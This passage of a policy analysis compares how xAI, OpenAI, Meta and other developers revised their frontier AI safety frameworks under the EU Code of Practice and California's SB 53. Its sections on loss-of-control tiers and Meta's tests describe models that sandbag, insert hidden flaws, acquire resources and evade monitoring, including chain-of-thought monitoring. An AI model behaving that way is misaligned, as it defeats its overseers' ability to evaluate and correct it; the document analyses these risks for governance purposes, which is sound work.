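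The figures were also lenient. If a user rephrased a restricted question 20 times, and each attempt independently had a 4% chance of getting through, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.96^20, or about 56%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a persistent user could clearly still succeed against a model that had passed the test. On MASK, a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed.

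xAI did have some information about capabilities. It listed four tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, covering virology, weapons-related knowledge, laboratory procedures and hacking, but attached no pass marks to them and said only that it planned to add more thresholds. It also named the stages of weapons work, from planning to laboratory methods, at which its filters would block detailed help.

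For cyberattacks, xAI relied on its basic policy of refusing clearly criminal requests, because outside assessments had found its models less capable than a human professional. That comparison was almost a capability threshold, but xAI did not say what it would do once a model matched a professional, except that it would reassess the risk with future releases.

### xAI's revision of June 2026

The June framework, by contrast, follows the Code. xAI (2026) replaced its two broad risk categories with the Code's four specified risks, citing the Code as their source. It also adopted the Code's sequence of identifying, analysing and accepting risks, and no longer named SB 53. As with Google, the Code's influence is clear from the wording. xAI will proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, which is almost exactly the rule in Measure 4.2.

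Some of xAI's June commitments are firmer than its earlier ones. In December, xAI had said that the expected benefits of a release could conceivably outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. In June it dropped that passage and said it would release a model publicly only if it found the risk acceptable. It also promised a full risk assessment at least once a year. It now plans its security against insiders and state-sponsored attackers, whereas it had previously claimed only enough protection to stop a motivated non-state actor.

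But xAI deleted both numerical limits and the names of the tests, including MASK. It says that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", adds safety margins and considers whether a model has reached a threshold, but it doesn't define any tiers or thresholds. It lists harmful manipulation as one of the four risks, but gives only the other three their own sections. The new framework therefore uses the Code's risk categories and vocabulary, but a reader can't apply it to any model.

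xAI's assessment of cyber risk changed considerably within six months. In December, it considered its models weaker than a professional hacker. In June, it wrote that frontier models could already give both unskilled and well-resourced attackers "meaningful uplift" in finding targets, developing exploits and carrying out attacks. Its list of safeguards had also changed considerably, and it said that it used filters and monitoring as well as refusals. But no published threshold set the level of danger at which the safeguards should change.

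xAI may have written proper tiers and sent them only to the AI Office, as the Code would allow. That would not help it in California, where the public text counts. The June document has the same title as the December one and appears to replace it, so xAI would have to argue that a general account of weighing evidence is enough. Removing the only two numerical conditions for release is also surely a material change that needs a public justification, and the June framework does not mention them.

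The deletion fits the prediction that fines make companies prefer vague thresholds, but does not prove it. xAI might have considered the old tests obsolete, or accidentally dropped the figures while reorganizing the text around the Code. Either way, the change makes a breach harder to prove. Under the December text, if xAI had deployed a system that answered 80 of 1,000 restricted questions, the Attorney General could have shown a breach with one test result. Under the June text, the state would have to argue that xAI was wrong to find the risk acceptable. California sets no shared minimum, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out, so no other number applies in place of the ones xAI removed.

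## OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The document is the company's SB 53 framework in California and, in the EU, the public summary of the fuller document that the Code requires. OpenAI also kept its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, as a voluntary policy. The new framework reuses many of the old one's definitions, so comparing them shows what OpenAI changed for regulators.

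### What OpenAI relied on from January to May

Until May, the Preparedness Framework probably served as OpenAI's public framework under SB 53. The best evidence is a dispute over a coding model released in February. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's safety report for the model, treated it as High in cybersecurity, a first for an OpenAI launch. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the Preparedness Framework required at that level.

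OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, and argued about what the Preparedness Framework's wording meant. If OpenAI had published a separate framework for California, it could simply have told the Midas Project that the Preparedness Framework didn't determine whether it had complied.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June, also lists only the Preparedness Framework for OpenAI, but lists two documents for Anthropic. This is weaker evidence, because the index missed the Frontier Governance Framework, which had been public for six days by then.

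The disputed wording is in a table that pairs each capability threshold with a risk and a list of safeguards. For High cyber capability, the list includes safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no further condition. The risk description in the next column mentions models that also have "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were needed only for models with both abilities and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The table's layout supports the critics' reading, though there is some sense in requiring a safeguard only where the risk it addresses exists.

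### The old definitions under new numbers

The new framework has three tiers each for cyber offence and CBRN weapons. Tier 2 corresponds to High in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 to Critical. "Same" in the table means that OpenAI kept the wording. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

| Level | Part of the definition | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
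| Cyber: High, now Tier 2 | Who gets the help | Not stated | "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" |
| | What the model does | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | Same, with "removing" for "removes" |
| | One way to do it | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Same |
| | Another way | Automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Same |
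| Cyber: Critical, now Tier 3 | One route | With tools, develops working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems, without human help | Same |
| | Another route | Plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal | Same, plus the word "the" and a hyphen |
| Biological and chemical: High, now Tier 2 | Actor | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Same, without quotation marks around "novice" |
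| | Baseline | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Same |
| | Help and harm | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Same |
| Biological and chemical: Critical, now Tier 3 | One route | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as one comparable to a new agent in the top US danger class | Same |
| | Another route | With equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat, without human help | Same |

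The only substantive addition is the phrase about small organizations. The April text did not specify an actor, so on its face the phrase narrows the threshold. Suppose a model can automate attacks, but only for a team with fifty specialists and a large data centre. The model would have reached High because a state agency could use it to multiply its operations, but arguably not Tier 2, because a gang of five could not use it. Such cases may be rare, since automation usually helps small groups most by replacing staff they don't have. OpenAI did not explain the change.

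The examples beside the cyber definition are also new. Those for Tier 2 include technical novelty in finding vulnerabilities and consistency in avoiding discovery. OpenAI labels them as examples, so they shouldn't change the threshold. If its staff treated them as conditions, however, a model that only repeated known attacks on a huge scale might stay in Tier 1.

OpenAI's weapons heading now lists all four CBRN risks, as the Code does, but the definitions of Tiers 2 and 3 mention only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI has therefore published no tier above Tier 1 for a model that could help someone build a radiological weapon. It repeats its 2025 explanation that nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting, and says it will keep working on threat models for nuclear and radiological risks.

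### What Tier 1 adds

Tier 1 has no counterpart in the April 2025 text, which dropped the "low" and "medium" levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on that revision, acknowledged that the lower levels arguably had no practical function, since every decent model would reach at least Medium and everyone accepted the release of Medium models. But it defended them as a scale that helped people think about how dangerous different models were.

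The new Tier 1 covers a wide range. For cyber offence, it runs from help no better than public sources to "material technical assistance" for live operations that use known methods. OpenAI's examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations. For CBRN, it runs from a minimal advantage over search engines to minor uplift or lower barriers for experts. The examples there include step-by-step instructions with specific parameters.

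Tier 1 is therefore less a threshold than a description of what falls short of High. It doesn't help meet the Code's requirement for a tier that the model has not yet reached, since Tiers 2 and 3 do that until a model reaches the top. Tier 1 makes clear that OpenAI may place a model in the lowest tier even if it makes weapons work easier for experts, which readers previously had to infer.

The CBRN tiers also use different baselines. Tier 1 compares the model with publicly available information or search engines, without giving a date, while Tier 2 compares it with the tools available in 2021. If free chatbots already coach novices well, a new model might add little to what is publicly available but a great deal to what a novice had in 2021, and so fit both descriptions. The sensible reading is that such a model has reached Tier 2, because it meets that definition in full, but OpenAI states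 no rule for overlaps.

### A lower figure for harm

The definitions may cover more than they did in 2025, even where the wording is the same, because OpenAI lowered the level of harm they are based on. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm starts at thousands of victims. The new framework's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident.

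If a model could coach a novice through making a known chemical weapon capable of killing 60 people, OpenAI could have argued under the April text that this was far below severe harm and that its threshold was never meant to cover it. That argument is much harder to make under the May text. But the tiers themselves contain no casualty figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI now tests for these smaller attacks or still runs the tests it designed for larger ones.

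OpenAI's figure counts only deaths, while SB 53 also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 400 would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's figure. The difference probably has little legal effect, because OpenAI's definition includes risks that meet the figure but isn't limited to them, and OpenAI states elsewhere that "systemic" risks cover all catastrophic risks under the California law. Anthropic's compliance framework, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, also refers to more than 50 fatalities and omits injuries. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic, or both companies may have shortened the law's wording in the same way.

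### Loss-of-control tiers

The Preparedness Framework has no category called loss of control. Its closest tracked category is AI self-improvement, which has two thresholds:

- **High:** the model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.
- **Critical:** the model fully automates AI research. Either it is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months running.

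OpenAI's example of the faster pace was four weeks per generation, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 rate. If OpenAI's models cut the time per generation to eight weeks, they would not meet this part of the Critical threshold. Future of Life Institute singled out this definition as the exception to OpenAI's mostly qualitative thresholds. Neither self-improvement threshold, however, appears in the new framework.

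The framework's loss-of-control tiers are defined by both general ability and stealth. At Tier 1, a model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of experts, and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. At Tier 2, it roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). At Tier 3, it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

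Much of this comes from the Preparedness Framework's Research Categories, abilities that OpenAI was studying in 2025 but had not given High and Critical thresholds.

| Research Category, April 2025 | Closest match in the May 2026 tiers |
|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Tier 3: works alone for extended periods |
| Sandbagging, or performing differently in safety tests than in real use | Tier 1 example: subtly underperforms when instructed |
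| Undermining safeguards, for example by planting vulnerabilities | Tier 2 example: inserts hidden flaws that survive expert review |
| Autonomous replication, including acquiring resources | Tier 3 example: acquires resources despite active countermeasures |

OpenAI has therefore added tiers for these research topics. The Code is the most likely reason, since it requires tiers for loss of control. But OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement", and none of their definitions mentions self-improvement, so it is unclear which part of the table OpenAI considers settled.

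The tiers also combine ability with stealth, so a model that matches human experts but always gets caught when it cheats is too capable for Tier 1's description and not stealthy enough for Tier 2's.

The same problem affects the most dangerous models. Suppose a model can automate all of OpenAI's research, but its overseers can still detect every attempt to escape their control. OpenAI would have to halt further development because the model would be at Critical under the Preparedness Framework, yet the model would not meet the full description of Tier 3. The voluntary policy and the legal document set different thresholds here, whereas their thresholds for cyber offence and weapons are nearly the same.

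### Harmful manipulation without tiers

OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and gives it a section among the risk tiers, but the section has no table and doesn't define a tier. OpenAI briefly states there that its approach is exploratory and that "this risk tier" may change substantially.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had already set thresholds for persuasion. Its Critical level described content persuasive enough to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of the challenges needed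 solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would handle them through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

The 2026 reasoning is similar. OpenAI argues that post-release monitoring and other system-level measures are the best way to address many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, and that pre-release model tests are less suitable.

This is reasonable because a persuasive article may look the same whether a student or a propaganda office requested it. The danger often depends on who sends it, to how many people and through how many fake accounts, and laboratory tests of the model provide little information about those factors. A company that monitors its own service might notice a thousand linked accounts producing the same political message.

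But monitoring starts only after the model is available, and it doesn't cover what a campaign does with the text on other platforms. Preferring monitoring as a safeguard also doesn't justify leaving the threshold undefined. OpenAI could have defined the threshold as a model that can plan and run a large influence campaign by itself, and named closer monitoring as the response. The blogger's objection to the 2025 removal applies here too. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but didn't think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

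The lack of a manipulation tier is a problem only under the Code, and OpenAI may have defined one in the full framework for the AI Office. If so, the public does not know what level of manipulation OpenAI considers dangerous.

### The Code's vocabulary

The new framework follows the Code's wording closely and covers risk identification, risk analysis and acceptance in the same order, under similar headings. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), the optional template for companies, also has similar headings, but METR worked from the Code too, so the similarity doesn't show that OpenAI used the template. OpenAI's one-sentence definition of loss of control combines language from the Code and SB 53. It begins with the inability to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model, which comes from the Code, and ends with SB 53's list of crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft).

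OpenAI's framework borrows most clearly from the Code in describing its capability tiers. Measure 4.1 of the Code allows companies to add risk estimates and "other suitable metrics" to their tiers. OpenAI says its cyber tiers incorporate "risk estimates and other suitable metrics", and calls them "measurable thresholds". It also says its CBRN tiers quantify capabilities against "uplift metrics".

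The definitions do not show that the tiers are measurable. Their only figure is the year 2021, and they contain no risk estimate, test score or measure of uplift. The tiers could still qualify under a looser reading of "measurable" that accepts expert judgement. A stricter reading would require the performance levels that OpenAI sets in advance for its automated tests, which it mentions but does not publish. OpenAI already used such levels under the Preparedness Framework, so calling the tiers measurable did not require any new measurement.

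### How OpenAI decides that a model has reached a tier

OpenAI does not assign a model's tier from automated tests alone. Suppose it decides in advance that 65 successes in 100 simulated intrusions would indicate that a model may have reached Tier 2. A model that succeeds 15 times has probably not reached it. A model that succeeds 70 times has passed the test, but OpenAI notes that passing does not establish that a model has reached a threshold. Staff would then look at further evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or a more expensive outside study. The final decision reflects "holistic judgment", a phrase copied from the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could still conclude that the model belongs in Tier 1.

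OpenAI writes in the framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did this with GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Anthropic's 2025 policy had made a similar burden of proof a rule, but OpenAI offers it as an example of what it has done "out of an abundance of caution" and does not commit to doing it again.

OpenAI commits to appropriate safety margins but does not say how large they are. It treats its test results as a lower bound on what users might later get a model to do.

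### Safeguards no longer attached to tiers

The largest change is in the safeguards for models that reach a tier. The Preparedness Framework lists safeguards beside every threshold, whereas the new framework has one general section on safeguards for all risks.

| Level | Consequence in the Preparedness Framework | Consequence in the Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| High or Tier 2, biological and chemical | Security controls and safeguards against misuse, both at the High standard | None specific to the tier |
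| High or Tier 2, cyber | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | None specific to the tier |
| Critical or Tier 3, both risks | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls | None specific to the tier |

In the new framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards that suit the model's capabilities and how the company releases it. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model unless further measures reduce it enough. This commitment limits release, but OpenAI decides how much risk is acceptable and whether the measures have reduced it enough.

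The older links between thresholds and safeguards were loose too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued in 2025 that the policy was not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards did not specify the level of assurance the safeguards had to provide. But the links did identify the kinds of safeguard to look for, so the Midas Project could make its allegation by pointing to a threshold, a safeguard listed beside it and a release. If OpenAI released a similar model under the new framework, the group would have to argue that the remaining risk was unacceptable, using evidence that OpenAI mostly holds.

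OpenAI kept its triggers for cyber offence and weapons but renumbered them. It also made a more substantive change by removing the specific consequences of meeting them from the document that binds it in California. The Code requires a framework to outline the safeguards for each tier, so the full text for the AI Office should contain them, but California has no fuller version.

Anthropic's compliance framework drew the same criticism. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher objected that the framework defined risk tiers but attached no binding mitigations to them. She warned that if the most safety-conscious company treated legislation as an exercise in minimizing its commitments, the rest of the industry would follow. OpenAI's document fits that warning, though OpenAI may also have kept the text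 general because that seemed the easiest way to satisfy two regimes at once.

### Why OpenAI keeps two documents

OpenAI designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements". It intends the older Preparedness Framework to define the company's own approach to the most serious risks, including where that goes beyond the law, and to help advance the science of managing them. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" and said the new framework applies relevant parts of it to specific regulatory obligations.

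OpenAI also notes that the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and that only the Frontier Governance Framework depends on legal computing thresholds. The Preparedness Framework could still apply to an unusually efficient model built with too little computing power to fall under either regime. These differences are a practical reason to keep the documents separate, since a single document would have to cover models above and below the thresholds and both scales of harm.

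These reasons explain why OpenAI wanted a second document, but not why that document omits the safeguards for each threshold. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's SB 53 framework until May, replacing it was surely a material change that required a published justification. The announcement explains the new framework's purpose but doesn't mention the omission. For later material updates, OpenAI promises a changelog with reasons within 30 days.

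The two documents are also not fully separate. OpenAI writes that they "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who makes release decisions. Under that appendix, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the Safety Advisory Group, though the board may reverse the decision. California's Attorney General could cite these references to argue that the older policy, including its safeguards for High and Critical capabilities, is still part of the framework OpenAI has to follow. OpenAI could answer that it named only the new document as its framework under the California law.

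## Companies outside the Code or outside SB 53

If regulation is making thresholds more alike, companies with different legal duties should have changed their thresholds in different ways. Comparing Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with each other can't test this, because all four signed the Code and come under SB 53. Meta declined to sign the Code, and Mistral AI signed it but may be too small for SB 53. Comparing these two with the other four gives only weak evidence, because there are few companies, they chose whether to sign, and all of them could copy from the same templates and had made the same commitments in Seoul.

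### Meta's position on the Code

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that it would not sign, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reports that Meta did join a separate voluntary EU code on labelling AI-generated content.

The AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the Code. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, a company that doesn't sign has to explain how its own measures satisfy the act, which it could do by comparing them with the Code's in a gap analysis. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Publishing a model's weights would not free Meta from these obligations, because the act's open-source exemption doesn't cover frontier models, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer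 to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Meta therefore has a reason to read the Code closely and to match it where that is easy. This makes a similarity between Meta and the signatories weaker evidence about the Code's effect than it would be if the Code did not influence Meta, and makes any remaining difference stronger evidence.

In California, Meta is in the same position as the other four. Its revenue is far above $500 million, and it wrote its latest framework partly for models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

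### What Meta changed in April 2026

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 to keep its Seoul promise, and replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026. The changelog lists no version in between, so unless Meta had a separate document for California, the 2025 text was still its framework when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. That text had no threshold for models that evade human control, one of the risks the law covers.

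| Feature | Regime that asks for it | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several levels | The Code; optional under SB 53 | Three | Three |
| Loss of control | Both | None | Two outcomes, with tests |
| Harmful manipulation | The Code | None | None |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Both | None | A topic for research, with no threshold |
| Machines that kill or injure people without human supervision | SB 53 | None | A topic for research, with no threshold |
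| Reports to authorities on risk from internal use | SB 53 | None | Summaries, "as appropriate" |

Meta already had three levels in 2025, before either regime was final, so its three levels in 2026 don't indicate regulatory influence, but the triggers did change. In 2025, a model reached Critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario (a route to one of Meta's listed catastrophes). A model now reaches High if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, and Critical if continued development alone could. Meta defines a substantial contribution as being a material factor.

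Meta's new wording is close to SB 53, which covers models that materially contribute to a disaster. The old test for Critical fitted the law badly because a model can contribute to an attack without being the only one that could. But the change is smaller than the wording suggests, because Meta already placed models that gave "significant uplift" at High in 2025.

Meta also changed its baseline. In 2025, it compared the cost of an AI-driven cyberattack with the price of similar services on the black market. It now compares such an attack with what attackers could do without frontier AI, and it counts a catastrophe as new only if nobody could cause it without general-purpose AI. A rival's release should therefore no longer raise the baseline. Google had made a similar change in September 2025. However, Meta's glossary still describes uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people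 with a task, as comparisons with people who have "existing AI models". Staff could therefore run a trial against one baseline and then apply a threshold written for another.

Much of the apparent weakening in the consequences is relabeling. Meta replaced "Stop development" with "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". But the 2025 text also required staff to reduce the risk of a High model to moderate, presumably so that Meta could then release it, and it let Meta resume developing a Critical model once it had identified adequate safeguards. The new text is slightly stricter for Critical models, since Meta must also have implemented and validated the safeguards. It is weaker on security, because Meta now promises "heightened access controls" for a Critical model, whereas in 2025 only "a small number of experts" could have access.

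### Meta's tests

Meta had no loss-of-control thresholds in 2025. It now tracks two outcomes: losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor the model in operation. Testing has two stages.

1. Staff check for basic abilities. A model passes this checkpoint if, for example, it can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or can carry out a side task without doing its main task noticeably worse.
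2. A model that passes faces harder tests. Staff examine whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta, or can recognise a monitoring system and get past it undetected.

The second stage also covers models that substantially accelerate AI progress "from historical rates", which is nearly the same as Google's first threshold for AI research. Google did not define the phrase. Under Meta's definition, models would have to saturate at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields within six months of the benchmarks' publication.

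For cyberattacks, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten tries at each. If the model's chance of solving them at least once in ten tries reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and will not deploy it until harder tests are complete. If the tries were independent, a model that succeeded on only 13% of them would reach this threshold, because 1 − 0.87^10 is about 75%. Confirming the rating might require the model to break into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without triggering an alert.

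Some of the other figures are lenient. For example, Meta would accept a model that refused or safely answered 80% of requests in a biological weapons test, and 40% when testers used typical methods to get around refusals. For loss of control, it gives a minimum score of 40% on MASK, the honesty test that xAI used until June. If the score is the share of cases in which the model does not lie, a model could lie in 60% of cases and pass.

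Meta never committed to measurable tiers, yet it published more test figures than Google or OpenAI did in their 2026 frameworks. xAI, a signatory, deleted the figures it had. The signatories may have given their figures to the AI Office in confidence, but the Code's requirement for measurable tiers does not explain why some companies publish figures and others don't.

Meta also ties its cyber levels to how it plans to deploy a model. For example, a model might score 70% on the simple challenges inside a Meta product, but 80% after outsiders have trained it further on hacking. It would stay at the lowest level for the product but be provisionally High for an open release. The distinction matters for Muse Wonder, Meta's newest model, because Meta has not said whether it will publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

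### Borrowed wording

Several passages in Meta's framework follow California's law. Meta counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its limit of 10^26 operations, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) reports that SB 53 does the same. Meta's example of physical harm, a swarm of commercial drones, involves a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a phrase from the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Employees can use Meta's reporting channel to report any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, a phrase from the law's section on whistleblowers.

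Other frameworks follow the Code's wording. Meta defines loss of control as losing the ability to "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" AI systems, which adds one verb to the Code's three. In the introduction to its framework, Meta promises to review the document at least annually and update it "as appropriate", much as SB 53 requires, according to Morrison Foerster's (2025) summary. Near the end, Meta also promises an update whenever it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy has been "materially undermined", phrases from the Code's Measure 1.3 that Google also used.

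Meta left out harmful manipulation, the one specified risk that the Code covers and SB 53 does not. The closest outcome it lists is fraud on a huge scale, such as automated romance and investment scams. This is theft, whereas harmful manipulation in the Code means the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour.

Meta omitted harmful manipulation under a rule from February 2025, before it had decided whether to sign the Code. The rule covers only catastrophes that are immediate or impossible to remedy, and Meta uses other processes for harms that unfold gradually. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 on comparable grounds, but it signed the Code and now lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. This difference between the companies is probably the best evidence that signing changed a company's risk categories, though signing may change little, since OpenAI's public text has no manipulation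 tier.

### Mistral, Microsoft and the others

SB 53's computing threshold is ten times the AI Act's, so a developer whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would have safety duties under the AI Act but not SB 53, whatever its revenue. Mistral may be in this position.

METR counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. Mistral was not among them, so there is no old or new text to compare. A company with only European duties may legally keep its thresholds private. Meta, which has to comply with the AI Act and also publish a framework under SB 53, published a 44-page framework.

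Meta published its first framework seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the law is unlikely to explain this difference. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had also published frameworks before the law took effect. The law has not led any of these companies to publish a framework for the first time, but it may stop companies from withdrawing their frameworks or letting them lapse.

In July 2025 Microsoft committed to signing the Code, but in METR's survey five months later its public framework did not cover manipulation. It covered only CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, each on a four-level scale from low to critical. Microsoft may have written manipulation tiers only for the AI Office, or added them to its public framework later. Anthropic did not add its own until March 2026, and xAI did not list the risk until June.

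Amazon's framework covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. NVIDIA listed persuasion and manipulation among its potential risks, but METR did not count it among the nine companies with capability thresholds. The survey gives no dates for any threshold changes at Microsoft, Amazon or NVIDIA, so none of them can be used for a before-and-after comparison.

No Chinese developer was among the twelve, not even Zhipu AI, which had made the Seoul promise. European regulators have some reach over Chinese companies, however. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission sent information requests to Chinese companies, among others, in August, though it did not name them.

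| Company | Signed the Code | Under SB 53 | Manipulation in its public framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | One critical level |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Tiers |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Listed, with no tier |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Listed, with no tier |
| Meta | No | Yes | Absent |
| Microsoft, as of December 2025 | Yes | Depends on its training compute | Absent |
| Mistral | Yes | Perhaps not | No framework published |

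### Which regime shaped the form

The Code seems to have had more influence on risk categories and vocabulary. All four companies that signed it and revised their frameworks now name manipulation as a risk, while Meta does not. SB 53 had a clearer effect on Meta's rules about which models its framework covers and what it reports to the authorities. Loss of control doesn't help distinguish the Code's influence from SB 53's, because both cover it. The category was also already in use, since METR found it in the framework of the Korean company Naver four months before Meta added it.

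Neither regime clearly explains the timing of Meta's update. A company rewriting its framework for California would have had good reason to finish by 1 January, as Anthropic and xAI did. Meta published its new text in April, on the day it launched Muse Spark. According to Fortune (2026), Meta had spent the previous nine months rebuilding how it develops AI. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) attributes the update to more capable models and greater autonomy, and does not name a law. Meta would have needed new tests for a model with new abilities in any case, but it would not have needed to borrow phrases from a statute.

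Meta may not have taken the borrowed phrases directly from the regulations. It could have found some of them in Google's framework, or worked from METR's published template. Meta's lawyers may also have been preparing for New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and, according to Kodama and Chen, requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53.

Later revisions will be even harder to trace to one regime. In September 2026, Meta joined Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in a voluntary White House accord, which Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts with the European rules. The accord came too late to have shaped Meta's April text, but it gives signatories and non-signatories of the Code another shared reason to revise their frameworks.

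The companies most willing to add a manipulation category may also have been the most willing to sign the Code, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out. Meta runs some of the world's largest social networks, so a threshold for influencing large populations could have been more awkward for it than for a company that mainly sells access to models. Meta might have left the category out even if it had never had to decide whether to sign the Code.

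## How far the published tiers match across companies

Outside reviewers have reached very different conclusions about safety frameworks, mostly because they measured different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. METR found that companies' policies share most of their parts, while another group gave the typical framework a score of 18%.

### What the reviews measured

In December 2025, METR compared twelve companies' policies by checking each for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. All twelve included deployment safeguards, accountability measures and a process for updates. The least common element, a plan to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, appeared in seven. Adding up METR's counts gives 89 elements of a possible 108, or 82%.

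A policy counted if it had the element in any form, so the 82% mostly reflects shared headings. For example, METR included xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, although xAI's two numerical limits applied to refusals and honesty. METR also noted that some policies differ substantially.

The biological thresholds that METR compared show some agreement in what they cover. At the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each had a threshold for models that could help people with a basic scientific or technical education make a weapon. This was the first of two levels at Anthropic and OpenAI but the third of four at Microsoft. Microsoft's second level covered helping experts with known threats, for which OpenAI had no threshold. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had a single threshold for both helping beginners and designing more damaging new weapons.

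In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the quality of twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

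The composite company's 54% gives some indication of how far the frameworks agree, although the study was not designed to measure this. If all twelve companies had published the same text, the composite would have scored the same as each of them. It scored 20 points higher than the best real company, so the good practices must be spread across different frameworks.

| Part of the framework | Best practice of all twelve combined | Median company | Gap in points |
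|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Safeguards | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The last row, which includes thresholds, has the smallest gap, partly because no company did well. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Two companies with unrelated thresholds could also earn the same low score. Stelling and colleagues caution that the scoring involves subjective judgement, and that a company's written commitments may not reflect what it does.

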